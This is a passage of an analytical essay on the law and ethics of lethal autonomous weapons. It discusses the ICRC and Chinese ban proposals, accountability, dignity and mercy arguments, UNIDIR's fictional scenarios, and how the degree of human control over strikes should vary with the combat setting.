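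The word "sufficiently" leaves a lot open. A user may know how often a weapon errs without knowing why it struck a particular truck. Gunners also know how widely shells scatter but not exactly where each one will land, so relying on statistics can't by itself be grounds for objection. The ICRC doubts that such knowledge is enough for complex swarms, because new behaviour can emerge when many drones interact. Test figures apply only to conditions like those of the test, and a swarm may meet a combination of conditions that nobody tried. A reasonable standard would require that the tests covered conditions like those in the search area, and that the limits on area, time and strikes would contain the effects of an error.

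Networks make this harder to establish. One drone's camera may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a third machine may attack, and these roles may change from strike to strike. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says that under the UN group's definition, people can't always determine in advance which combination of parts counts as the weapon. Without knowing which camera will identify the target, a commander doesn't know how often it makes mistakes.

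A communications link lets an operator stop a weapon, but it helps little if nobody understands the weapon well enough to know when to stop it. The link helps much more when the weapon is predictable but its surroundings are not. In such surroundings, a reliable tank-hunting munition might be lawful with a link and unlawful without one, while an erratic munition would probably be unlawful either way.

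The UN text gives commanders little help with these checks. The group dropped explainability as well as predictability and reliability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

### Weapons that change after activation

People can assess a weapon only as it is when they activate it. If it keeps learning after that, it may differ from the weapon they tested by the time it strikes. The ICRC therefore considers such weapons probably indiscriminate by nature.

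That objection applies to a munition that updates its target profile, but not to one that only learns how the wind affects its flight, because the second still strikes the same kinds of target. After hitting two troop carriers with canvas covers, a munition that updates its profile might start treating canvas as the defining feature of a troop carrier, and the officer who released it would have approved neither the new profile nor its error rate.

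Developers can avoid the problem by letting the software learn between missions, testing the new version and locking it before release. The weapon then can't adapt to a new type of decoy until somebody updates it. Hua's argument that learning weapons may one day spare more civilians supports letting them learn, but not during an attack that nobody can stop.

### People who surrender or are wounded

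Objects can change status between activation and the strike, as the bus that carries soldiers does, and people can do so within seconds. IHL protects civilians unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities, and it protects soldiers who surrender or are too wounded or sick to fight.

The facts that determine whether a person may be attacked are often not visible. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. The law still protects a thief who wants to sell them for personal gain, but one who means to help the enemy may be a lawful target. A camera would record the same theft either way. Surrender also has no single agreed sign. Belgium and France, among others, treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier bending to put down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. A wounded soldier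 may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards enemy lines to get help.

The usual limits set in advance do little about this. Cutting a search from two hours to twenty minutes greatly reduces the chance that a civilian truck will arrive, but twenty minutes is still plenty of time for a soldier to be hit and collapse.

An autonomous weapon may select a person who surrendered or collapsed several minutes earlier, in full view of its sensors. Defenders of these weapons can reply that soldiers also surrender while a shell is in the air, and even an attentive drone operator can't spare someone who raises their hands after the last abort point. In those cases, though, the person surrenders when the attack can no longer be stopped. The ICRC argues that using autonomous weapons in swarms or in large numbers could leave no survivors. Depending on the circumstances, this could violate the ban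 on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that nobody will be left alive.

The ICRC also maintains that only humans can reliably interpret such signs. That claim is as much about technology as about law, and it may not hold as technology improves. Software could already be set not to fire at anyone who is lying down or has raised their hands. But enemy soldiers would soon learn to lie down whenever they heard a drone, so armies would be tempted to switch the precaution off. Protecting those who surrender therefore depends both on whether a weapon can recognise surrender and on whether its users are willing to lose targets.

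### Two bans the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC wants to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons as well as unpredictable ones. Its proposed wording covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and weapons whose target profile represents people in some other way. The ban would apply to development as well as use, and would protect soldiers as well as civilians. It would not cover a weapon that attacks tanks, even though they have people inside.

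The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking IHL. It also fears that police forces would adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them.

States have banned other weapons early, and the ICRC cites the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 on certain exploding bullets and the CCW protocol on blinding lasers as examples. It argues that a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would likewise work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed them, while armed forces still use autonomous weapons mainly against objects.

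A significant risk of violations does not make every use a violation, and the ICRC describes its specific prohibitions as additions to existing law. The anti-personnel ban binds a commander today only if national orders include it. According to JURIST, Stop Killer Robots criticised the November mandate for delaying such prohibitions.

Even if states adopted the anti-personnel ban, it would not cover some drones that kill people. If the Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia were looking for propane tanks, as Ukrainian investigators believe, their target profile represented an object, and the ban would not have applied. The ICRC's separate proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature would have ruled out propane tanks, so both proposals are needed.

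### China's five characteristics

China has also proposed a ban, based on what a weapon can do rather than whom it targets. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists five basic characteristics of "unacceptable" weapons. The table applies them to a munition that has no link to an operator while it searches the valley for tanks.

| Characteristic | China's description | Munition without a link |
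|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Sufficient explosive charge and means to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to end the operation once it has started | Yes, unless a built-in timer counts |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, because it has a target profile |
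| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its functions beyond human expectations | No, if its software is locked |

China suggested that states could prohibit weapons that have all five characteristics, following the example of the protocol on blinding lasers. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) criticises this as a "remarkably narrow line" that leaves out many weapons, including some that China is developing. The proposed ban is indeed narrow. A weapon that kills regardless of its targets is already unlawful under IHL, so a ban that requires this characteristic and four others would forbid hardly anything new.

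China's description of acceptable weapons is much stricter. They must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them "at any time". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has also called for efforts to ensure that humans can do this. The munition in the table is not unacceptable, because it lacks two of the five characteristics, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it.

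China doesn't seem to intend its standard for acceptable weapons to apply to every weapon outside the ban, since in September 2026 it asked for deactivation capabilities only "as needed". If it did apply the standard that widely, its position would be stricter than the ICRC's, which allows a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism where a human can't deactivate the weapon.

Ruling out every weapon that cannot be stopped after release would be too broad, because it would exclude a torpedo that runs for a few minutes. The test is more useful when it also considers how long the weapon will run and how uncertain conditions will be during that time. Nobody needs to recall a weapon that will stop before anything relevant can change. But if a weapon will search for hours among objects whose status may change, the inability to stop it is a strong reason not to release it.

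### Who answers for a death

A weapon can meet all these legal tests and still kill someone nobody chose to kill. One objection is that nobody may then be answerable for the death. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the GGE in March that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control over weapons.

Whether this requires a human at the moment of the strike depends on what the phrase means. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) uses it narrowly, for a human who can intervene in the targeting decision while the weapon is engaging a target, but notes that others include the design of the weapon and the decision to deploy it. The campaigners' claim is plausible on the broad meaning but goes too far on the narrow one, because armies can hold an officer responsible for releasing an autonomous weapon, just as they can hold an artillery officer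 responsible for shells that land out of sight.

The comparison with artillery is less helpful when many people contribute to a mistake. Suppose a programmer set the threshold for a match too low, a tester never tried trucks with canvas covers, and an officer trusted the test report without reading its limits. Each can blame the others for the death of the family in the truck. An army can reduce this problem by naming, before the weapon is released, one person who approves the mission and knows the weapon's limits. It also needs records of what the weapon detected and why it fired. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS included effective mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents. Those mechanisms would be much less useful without traceability, but the group removed its reference to traceability, among others, from the final text.

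An autonomous weapon can kill the wrong person even though everyone involved acted reasonably, in which case nobody is at fault. The same is true when a soldier makes a reasonable mistake. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whom Shany and Shereshevsky cite, has proposed "war torts" for autonomous weapons, under which a state could owe compensation even if no individual had committed a crime.

Adding a human at the last moment can put responsibility on the wrong person. Hawley thought this happened when an Army board held the Patriot tactical director responsible for the F/A-18 shootdown. An operator with five seconds to veto a strike might take the blame for a decision that others had effectively made months earlier. A well-informed decision before release best meets the demand that someone answer for a death, and a human at the moment of the strike helps meet it only if that person has a real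 chance to judge.

### Killing by a mechanical match

Critics who appeal to dignity object to how the person is killed, even if someone is held responsible afterwards. Shany and Shereshevsky describe two versions of the argument. The first is that a machine can't understand or value the life it takes, so it treats its victim as a mere object, and only a moral agent should decide to kill. The second is that a decision to kill is justified only if a human has reflected on it. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom they quote, holds that "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes."

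Both versions have difficulty accounting for the people who release the weapon. The officer and the programmers are moral agents who can reflect and who intend the weapon to kill. Shany and Shereshevsky themselves say it is unclear what morally separates the officer's and programmers' decision from that of a soldier on the battlefield, provided that the attack is lawful and the target legitimate. The soldier may also be relying on coordinates from a distant command centre.

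A defender of the dignity argument can answer that the officer decided to kill people of a certain kind, while the soldier decided to kill a particular person. On that reading, the argument does require a human close to the strike who looks at the individual and judges that killing them is permissible.

But artillery crews don't look at individuals either. They may shell a trench without knowing whether ten people or none are inside. Anyone who accepts artillery has to explain why it is worse for software to match people to a target profile. A possible answer is that with an autonomous weapon, a person's shape or movement becomes the reason they are killed, whereas a shell doesn't sort people at all. That difference is real, but it is hard to see why being killed this way should matter more to the victim than being killed by a shell fired at a map reference.

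Mines are a weaker comparison for defenders of autonomous weapons, because most states have banned anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches or comes near them. But those states banned them mainly because they harm civilians, so the ban doesn't show that they accepted the dignity argument.

The hardest reply is that autonomous weapons might make fewer errors. If soldiers clearing an area would mistakenly kill ten civilians and an autonomous weapon would kill five, insisting on soldiers means five more civilians die for the sake of how the decision is made. That insistence fits poorly with the pragmatism of IHL, which Shany and Shereshevsky illustrate with the rule that both sides have the same duties however unjust one side's cause is. The rule sets aside who deserves blame to reduce suffering. Some scholars argue on similar grounds that the law might permit or even require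 autonomous weapons that comply with it better than people do.

Someone can still hold that dignity outweighs some additional deaths, but they should say how many. The figures of ten and five are invented, and nobody has comparable counts of the deaths caused by soldiers and by autonomous weapons in the same fighting.

Having a human approve a strike may not satisfy the dignity argument. An operator who approves a blurred shape on a screen after five seconds has hardly recognised anyone's worth. If dignity requires attention to each person targeted, it rules out hurried approval as well as autonomous weapons. Sharkey rejects having a human approve a single target proposed by software for a similar reason.

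### The freedom not to kill

Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid these difficulties by asking what a soldier may refuse to do. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but doesn't oblige them to, so a soldier can decline to shoot a lawful target out of pity or for no reason anyone can explain. An autonomous weapon systematically uses force to the full extent the law allows. For this reason they object to such weapons even if the weapons are more precise than people and never break the law.

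Their main illustration comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who retells an incident from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot and unlikely to hit a running man at a hundred yards, but he also held back partly because of the trousers, which made the man look to him like a fellow human being rather than a "Fascist".

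A similar argument is that machines lack compassion, a concern the UN Human Rights Committee raised in 2019 in its comment on the right to life. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies that a fair comparison must also count the soldiers who show no compassion and deliberately kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky think the compassion argument has merit, but they base their own case on human choice, because the outcome remains open until the end as long as a human makes the decision.

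Under this argument, a human must be involved at or near the moment of the strike. An officer who releases a weapon at noon can refuse to release it, but can't spare a man who will lose his trousers at one o'clock. The human doesn't strictly have to approve each strike, because Shany and Shereshevsky accept a human "in, or on" the loop, and someone with a veto can also refuse. But that person must be able to see whom the weapon is about to kill. Someone who can take back control but depends on reports from elsewhere has much less freedom to refuse.

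Artillery again limits this argument, because gunners can refuse to fire but can't see the man on the trench. If losing the chance of mercy makes a weapon unacceptable, then much accepted warfare is unacceptable too. Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that the loss is real in both cases, and that armies should not extend it to close-range encounters where soldiers can still choose mercy. That answer is a stronger argument against machines that replace infantry than against missiles that replace other missiles.

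An army could also program a weapon not to fire at anyone who is unarmed or running away, even where the law would allow a strike. This would answer the complaint that machines always use all the force the law permits. It would not allow for a person deciding in the moment not to shoot, which is what mattered in Orwell's case.

It is also unclear how often soldiers spare lawful targets. Walzer collected five cases, which show that it happens but not how many lives it saves, or how that number compares with the number of people whom frightened or angry soldiers kill unlawfully. An army can encourage mercy towards an enemy, which is lawful, and punish murder, but it can't recruit people who are capable only of mercy.

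Remote operators may have little opportunity to refuse a strike. A supervisor who checks four proposed strikes a minute is unlikely to notice what a particular person is doing, even if it would be a reason to hold fire. But distance alone doesn't prevent an operator from noticing. The pilot of a first-person-view drone may sit kilometres away and still watch one soldier closely for the last seconds of the flight, which is more than an artillery crew sees. To be able to refuse, an operator needs time, a clear picture and a commander who tolerates refusal.

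Shany and Shereshevsky find some support in IHL for a legal duty to keep such a human, but more in human rights law. The UN text doesn't strengthen their case, because the group dropped the reference to ethics and narrowed the text from all international law to IHL, according to Human Rights Watch. For now, the freedom not to kill is mainly a moral reason for a state to adopt a stricter policy than the law requires.

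### A weapon that hunts warships

Suppose a navy releases an underwater weapon that searches for one class of enemy warship in a remote stretch of sea. The weapon has no communications link, runs for six hours and can strike once. Its software is locked, and patrols have found no civilian ships nearby.

This weapon can pass the legal tests. Its target profile describes a military objective by nature, and its effects are foreseeable if the navy has tested it against similar ships in similar water. A merchant ship is unlikely to enter the area and would not normally match the profile. A warship can surrender too, but it does so far less often and less suddenly than an infantry soldier. The limit of one strike also matters because a second could kill wounded or shipwrecked sailors left in the water by the first, whom IHL protects.

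The commander who approves the release can answer for it. The objections from dignity and mercy are harder to answer, since many sailors may die because their ship matched a profile, and nobody can call off the attack once the weapon is in the water. But a crew that fires an ordinary anti-ship missile doesn't see the sailors it kills either. Anyone who accepts such missiles therefore has little ground for rejecting this weapon because of the missing human. The view that a person must consider each death would rule out both.

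### A weapon that hunts fighters in a town

Now suppose that an army releases a drone over a town to find and attack enemy fighters, whom it identifies by their weapons, clothing and movements. It too has no link to a human operator. Suppose also that 480 civilians and 20 fighters come into its view. The drone correctly recognises 90% of the fighters and strikes once at each person it identifies as a fighter. Three of the 20 fighters have surrendered or are badly wounded, and it can't tell them from the others.

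| Civilians it mistakes for fighters | Civilians struck | Surrendered or wounded fighters struck | Share of strikes that hit protected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 | 2.7 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 2.7 | 17% |
| None | 0 | 2.7 | 15% |

Even with a 1% error rate, a third of the strikes hit people the law protects, because civilians far outnumber fighters. Better recognition of civilians removes much of the problem, but a drone that never mistook a civilian for a fighter would still direct 15% of its strikes at people already out of the fight. An officer who knows this can't treat those deaths as unforeseen accidents.

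Soldiers might do worse in the same town. If a future drone reliably recognised when people were surrendering or wounded, and killed fewer protected people than any available alternative, the duty to minimise civilian harm could favour using it. In that case, existing law and the ICRC's proposal would differ, because the proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons would apply however good the drone became. The case for a permanent ban would then rest more on the risk of misuse and the ethical arguments than on the number of mistakes.

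The ethical arguments are also stronger here than at sea, because the drone selects individual people, often at distances where a soldier could have looked at them and decided not to shoot. Naming a responsible officer meets only the demand for accountability.

On present evidence, this mission should not go ahead without a human. It could be acceptable if an operator approves each strike and has time to look and information beyond the drone's own label. If the link to the operator fails over the town, the drone should immediately stop attacking people, including anyone it has identified but the operator has not yet approved as a target.

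## Matching the arrangement to the combat setting

An underwater weapon that hunts warships might be lawful without anyone in contact with it, but a drone over a town needs an operator who approves each strike. Neither arrangement would suit a ship under missile attack, which needs automatic fire that its crew can stop.

States accept in principle that the human role should vary in this way. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that the parties to the CCW agreed in 2019 to consider the operational context when deciding how people and weapons should interact. The UN draft of June 2026 also lists context as one factor in determining "the appropriate level of human judgement and control". Neither document specifies what level each context requires.

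### Six variables

Six features of a mission do most to determine which arrangement suits it:

- **Civilian presence:** how many people and objects the weapon could hit by mistake, or harm while hitting the right target.
- **Pace of change:** how soon the information behind the launch stops being true.
- **Time to decide:** how long a human has between the detection of a target and the last moment to act.
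- **Reliability of the link:** whether an order will reach the weapon in time.
- **Type of target:** whether the target's legal status will last until the strike, and whether there are people inside it.
- **Cost of not firing:** what happens if the weapon holds fire on a real target.

Human judgement shortly before a strike can add most when civilians are near, the scene changes quickly and the target's status is uncertain. It requires enough time and a working communications link. In some missions, such as a search for trucks in a busy valley under heavy jamming, that judgement is badly needed but nobody can make it. No control arrangement solves that problem, so the commander has to change the mission, perhaps by waiting until the road is empty, or call it off.

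How much weight the harm from not firing should get depends on who would die in a mistaken shot. Suppose a missile that gets through kills *L* people on average, and a mistaken shot kills *A*. If every life counts the same, firing saves lives on average only when the probability that the object is a missile exceeds *A* / (*A* + *L*). If the missile would kill 20 people and the object might instead be an airliner carrying 200, the threshold is 200/220, or 91%. If the object could only be a missile or a friendly jet with a crew of two, the threshold is 2/22, or 9%.

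The difference between the two thresholds helps explain why a radar contact that justifies an automatic shot in mid-ocean may not justify one under an air route. But the calculation is not a legal test, because an attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target whatever the result. No navy should fire on a 9% chance while it still has time to check.

### UNIDIR's fictional war

The compendium by Persi Paoli and colleagues lets planners try out such judgements on detailed missions. Of its 43 scenarios, 29 are set in a war between two invented states, Alpha and Beta. The other 14 take place five years later, when Alpha is fighting an armed group on its own territory. Each scenario describes a mission, its targets and one or more ways of using an autonomous weapon. It also gives favourable, adverse and uncertain versions of conditions such as intelligence, civilian presence and electronic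 interference.

Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend starting with the basic story, adding complications gradually, and reassessing the legal conclusions as conditions change. For every scenario, they also ask whether the autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as an ordinary weapon with the same effect. They leave out real weapons, doctrine and rules of engagement so that states can add their own and compare their reasoning without revealing secrets. UNIDIR plans a digital version that users can customise.

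The scenarios don't include answers, so two states can work through the same scenario and reach opposite conclusions. States need rules to turn the variables into a decision.

### If-then rules

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, propose a set of such rules. They wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the group that Sharkey chaired. They begin with three objections to autonomous weapons: that the weapons will break IHL, leave nobody accountable and violate human dignity. From each objection they derive a role for the human:

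- **Fail-safe:** human control must prevent a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or to excessive civilian harm.
- **Accountability:** if the weapon breaks the law, somebody must meet the legal conditions for responsibility.
- **Moral agency:** a person, and not a machine, must make the decisions that affect the lives, bodies and property of others, including enemy soldiers.

Human control is meaningful only if the person can act as a fail-safe, answer for the result and exercise moral agency. This standard is hard to meet with limits set in advance. An officer who understands the weapon and approves its release can answer for the result, but can't act as a fail-safe when something unforeseen happens. Whether the officer's decision satisfies the requirement of moral agency depends on the disputed arguments about dignity.

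Each rule sets how much control a human must have if a mission has certain properties. These properties are of three kinds. *What* properties include whether the weapon attacks or defends, whether it strikes people, occupied objects or empty ones, and whether planners already know the targets or the weapon searches for targets of opportunity. *Where* properties describe how the surroundings change and whether they contain civilians, friendly forces or the enemy's autonomous systems. *How* properties concern the weapon's sensors and software, particularly anything that makes it less predictable.

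The "then" part selects one of five levels, which Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt from Sharkey's scale.

| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a human chooses | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve it | By agreed exception, for targets known from planning or in places without civilians, such as deserts and the high seas |
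| 4 | Software selects and attacks, while a human supervises and can override or abort | By agreed exception, for purely defensive weapons |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks within goals set beforehand | Never, unless area and time are so tight that each targeting decision traces back to a human |

The default applies to every weapon and use unless states have agreed on an exception. Sharkey rejected levels 3 and 4, but Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that each can be enough in the right setting. If planners have already chosen a target, the operator at level 3 only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. In an empty desert there are no civilians to protect, but the operator can still check whether enemy soldiers are wounded or surrendering. Their example for such a place is the SGR-A1, a South Korean robotic sentry on the border with the North. It can reportedly work without a human,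 though South Korea had apparently not used it that way when they wrote.

They treat loitering, learned decision-making and swarming as strong reasons to return to levels 1 and 2. They also want operators to receive information they can understand and an explanation of why the weapon proposes a strike. Defence against a sudden attack may leave too little time for this, so they suggest a special regime for it. For instance, the display might colour each incoming object by how closely it resembles a known projectile.

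### Where level 1 ends and level 5 begins

The distinction between choosing a target and choosing a category of targets matters as much in this model as in the UN definition. Several missiles ordered to "destroy that specific line of enemy tanks" may divide the tanks among themselves so that no two hit the same one. Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as level 1, because a human chose the tanks.

They reach a different conclusion about the British Brimstone missile when it searches a box on the map for targets. The missile can't loiter, so the operator must already be fairly sure the box contains a target. They call this a borderline case but would not make it an exception, because the missile itself chooses what to strike.

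The Brimstone's history gives them some support. An early version worked only in this autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a version with laser guidance, so that a person could select the target. The request is good evidence that one experienced user found limits set in advance inadequate for that campaign, but it doesn't show that the RAF would have objected to the same mode against a tank column in open desert.

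### The "wider loop" and other single formulas

Amoroso and Tamburrini developed their rules because they think any single formula for human control is either too loose or too strict. Their example of a loose one is the "wider loop", which the Dutch government advocated. Under this approach, commanders exercise meaningful human control when they choose targets and weapons while planning an attack. If they do this properly, it requires no further human decision after the weapon is released.

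The approach has a sound basis, because much of the judgement in a modern attack takes place during planning. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that it has some use when planners know where a target is. They consider it largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity, which planners have never seen. They argue that among civilians it leaves the state unable to fulfil its duty of care, because the state's agents can no longer influence what happens. They also quote the ICRC, which told the GGE in 2019 that the concept does not adequately capture the human control IHL requires.

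However, planning can include strict limits on area and time, which leave much less to influence later. The exception to level 5 is a partial concession to the Dutch argument, since it implies that sufficiently tight limits can make the weapon's choices a human's choices, and the dispute is about how tight they must be. Planning is a poor substitute for later control if the weapon is free to loiter for hours, but it works much better if the weapon is confined to one target in an empty place for a few minutes.

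A rule that requires human approval for every strike fails in the opposite way because it would rule out the usual operation of Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and the German MANTIS system, all of which shoot down incoming projectiles. Few people dispute that these weapons are lawful in that role, and waiting for approval would endanger the people they defend while doing little for anyone else.

The United States also rejects uniform rules, and told the GGE in 2018 that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". But its position is much more permissive than that of Amoroso and Tamburrini, who would require close control unless states agreed otherwise. Agreeing that control should vary therefore resolves little of the disagreement until states also decide what applies when no rule covers the case.

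### Five settings

The table applies the six variables to five missions. Its last two rows compare the arrangement the evidence seems to support with the result under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules.

| | Ship facing missiles in open sea | Air defence under a civil air route | Anti-radar strike beyond radio contact | Vehicles in a populated town | Underwater weapon out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
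| Civilian presence | Very low | High, in the air and below | Low at an isolated site | High | Low in remote waters |
| Pace of change | Slow, apart from the attack itself | Minutes | Minutes if the radar is mobile | Seconds | Hours |
| Time to decide | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | Ample before launch, none after | Often minutes | Ample before launch, none after |
| Link | Direct, on board | Direct, but the crew needs outside data | None | Available until jammed | None |
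| Target | Missile with no crew | Missile, drone or possibly an airliner | Military radar and its crew | Vehicles, some of them civilian | Warship and its crew |
| Cost of not firing | Possible loss of the ship | Damage and deaths at the defended site | Continued danger to aircraft | Usually a delay | Usually a delay |
| **Arrangement** | Pre-set limits plus a veto | Approval, except for tracks no airliner could produce | Pre-set limits, only at an isolated site and for a short search | Approval of each strike | Pre-set limits, only in remote waters, with one strike |
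| **Amoroso and Tamburrini** | Level 4 | Level 4 | Excluded unless limits are extremely tight | Level 1 or 2 | Excluded unless limits are extremely tight |

**A ship facing missiles.** The crew can restrict the automatic mode to objects above a certain speed that are heading for the ship, keep a veto, and switch the mode on only after checking the airspace. The automatic mode should not extend to other targets. In one UNIDIR scenario, fast attack craft approach a convoy that includes three merchant ships. In the adverse version, the radar contacts might be missile boats or fishing vessels. A boat moving at 20 metres a second takes more than 12 minutes to cover 15 km, which the missile in the earlier example covered in 50 seconds. A missile boat can fire long before it arrives, but the crew will often still have time to identify it and approve an attack on it. Boats also carry people who may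 surrender or end up in the water. The ship may therefore need a veto for missiles and approval for boats in the same battle.

**Air defence under a civil air route.** Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for level 4 depends on what the weapon does, so a purely defensive system qualifies wherever it is used. The Patriot shootdowns and the destruction of Flight 655 happened because defensive systems operated among friendly or civilian aircraft. The exception should therefore also depend on where the system is used, and the format of their rules easily allows this. A crew could leave automatic fire on for ballistic missiles that fall faster and more steeply than any airliner flies, and use live information from air traffic control to decide whether to approve fire on anything else.

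Correct identification doesn't remove all the danger. In UNIDIR's scenario of a drone formation approaching an airbase, Persi Paoli and colleagues ask where the defenders should engage it, because debris may fall on populated areas. Sensors may also disagree about how many drones there are and whether they are armed. Closing the air route before an attack would help more than any display, because it would make the setting more like the open sea. If the route stays open and an ambiguous track can't be resolved in time, the weapon should hold fire, even though the base will sometimes be hit as a result.

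If an anti-radar munition has no link to its operator, whether to use it depends on where it will search. A radar on an uninhabited headland could be a suitable target for a munition that searches for 20 minutes after a fresh reconnaissance flight. But a mobile radar driving at 30 km/h can travel 10 km in that time, possibly into a town. The search area must therefore end far enough from the nearest houses that the munition can't follow the radar there.

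UNIDIR's closest scenario is much harder. A mobile air-defence unit moves between residential blocks and imitates civilian communication signals, while rooftop antennas transmit on overlapping frequencies. The launcher and radar are still military objectives by nature, but the munition may home in on the wrong transmitter or kill people in the flats around the right one. Alpha's aircraft remain in danger while the unit survives, which is a reason to find a weapon with a working link or another way to suppress the radar, but doesn't make an unsupervised search of the city any safer.

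**Vehicles in a populated town.** UNIDIR describes a convoy of armoured vehicles, military trucks and commercial vehicles, one of which carries munitions or air-defence parts. Nobody knows which one, civilian traffic shares the road, and the military trucks may resemble ordinary freight vehicles. A target profile can't identify the vehicle carrying the cargo, because it may look like the others. A human operator would need better information to identify it, such as a report from someone who saw the loading. Without that, the operator should approve attacks on the armoured vehicles at most, and only after checking who is near them.

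Holding fire can also endanger civilians later, because the convoy will enter a more populated part of the corridor if Alpha waits too long. This is a good reason to make the decision earlier, while the convoy is on an emptier stretch of road, rather than to remove the operator, who has most to contribute where the traffic is mixed.

Limits set in advance can protect fixed objects well from an underwater weapon. In one UNIDIR scenario, a submarine is near a communications cable that serves both sides and several neutral states. A boundary can keep the weapon away from the cable, but it protects a maintenance vessel working on the cable less well, because the vessel can move and may be hard to distinguish from a submarine on sonar.

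In another scenario, Beta considers autonomous weapons that would attack vessels entering a closed zone in a strait. Merchant ships still use the strait, and in the adverse version their signatures resemble those of warships. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether presence in the zone alone could make a ship a military objective. It normally should not for a merchant ship passing through, since sailing through a strait does not in itself contribute to military action. A navy that wants to close the strait should use ships that can inspect the vessels they stop. Weapons without a communications link should be used only in remote waters that patrols have just checked.

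### Where competent judges would disagree

People who agree on the facts still disagree about whether to allow the anti-radar munition and the underwater weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher's test of reasonableness could allow both weapons, as could the ICRC's stricter conditions. Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably reject both, because neither weapon leaves a human to act as a fail-safe.

Much depends on what the commander knows about the individual target. If a patrol has just seen a particular warship in the area, and no similar ship is near, the commander comes close to choosing that ship. If the navy knows only that a warship of this class might pass within six hours, the commander leaves much more of the choice to the weapon. The first mission might meet even Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for extremely tight limits. It is reasonable to allow the second in empty water because so little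 can go wrong there, even though no human has closely chosen the target.

Judges may also agree on the variables but weigh them differently. At the base under the air route, an officer responsible for 500 soldiers may want a shorter wait before automatic fire than an aviation official would accept. IHL requires feasible precautions but does not specify how long the wait should be. In the town, judges may disagree about whether an operator can properly approve a single target that software proposes. These disagreements concern values and human psychology, so better sensors would reduce them but not end them.

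### When the setting changes during the mission

A ship that sails from empty ocean into a busy strait should change its control arrangement before it arrives, even if its weapons stay the same. At 10 metres a second, a ship 12 km from an air route has 20 minutes to obtain flight information and switch from letting operators veto attacks to requiring their approval. Crews are more likely to do this if planners have written down in advance what should prompt the change. For each variable, planners can describe how conditions might worsen and specify what the crew will do if they do.

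UNIDIR's "uncertain" versions need a rule too. If nobody knows whether the lower floors of a building are empty, the crew should act as though people are there. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to fire would benefit from not knowing.

Tightening control should usually be easier than loosening it. Any operator who sees a civilian vehicle could immediately require approval for further strikes, while a return to automatic fire would need the commander's permission and a new check of the area. On a ship already under attack, however, suddenly requiring approval for all targets could let a missile through, so the crew could tighten control only in the sector where an airliner has appeared. Changing modes should also cancel any pending engagement, to avoid the kind of accidental Patriot launch that Hawley describes.

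A weapon that nobody can contact can respond only to changes that it detects itself, such as crossing a boundary or running out of time. Planners must therefore choose its control arrangement for the worst setting they can reasonably foresee at any point in the search. If that setting would call for human approval, they should not launch the weapon, however empty the area looks at the start.

### Whether flexible rules drift towards less control

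A weakness of flexible rules is that they give the most discretion to the people under the most pressure. A commander who wants to attack also judges whether the area is empty, whether the target is clear and whether delay would do harm. Each successful mission makes the next exception easier to approve, a drift similar to the one Bode and Watts describe in air defence.

The communications link is the easiest variable to abuse. A commander can argue that jamming makes human approval impractical, so the requirement should be dropped. Enemy jamming would then determine how much protection civilians receive. An unreliable link should instead rule out missions that need human control close to the time of the strike.

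Honest mistakes also add up. If planners judge each of the six variables correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will get all six right on only 53% of missions. Many of these errors won't matter, but planners who want the mission to go ahead will probably err in its favour more often than against it.

A uniform rule would be easier to teach and harder to argue around. But human control can weaken under it too, as when an operator formally approves every strike but has five seconds to examine each one. Crews would also be tempted to ignore a rule that left their ships defenceless, perhaps in other settings as well. Judging by context can lead to stricter control, as it did when British forces wanted a human to select targets for the Brimstone missile in Afghanistan.

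Flexible rules can guard against drift by setting minimum conditions that apply in all combat situations. These might include limits on area and time, locked software, an officer accountable for the weapon's release, a record of each engagement, and a ban on attacking people without human approval. Amoroso and Tamburrini would add training, understandable displays and a near-total exclusion of level 5. Minimums prevent the worst trade-offs, but commanders may come to treat them as all they are expected to do.

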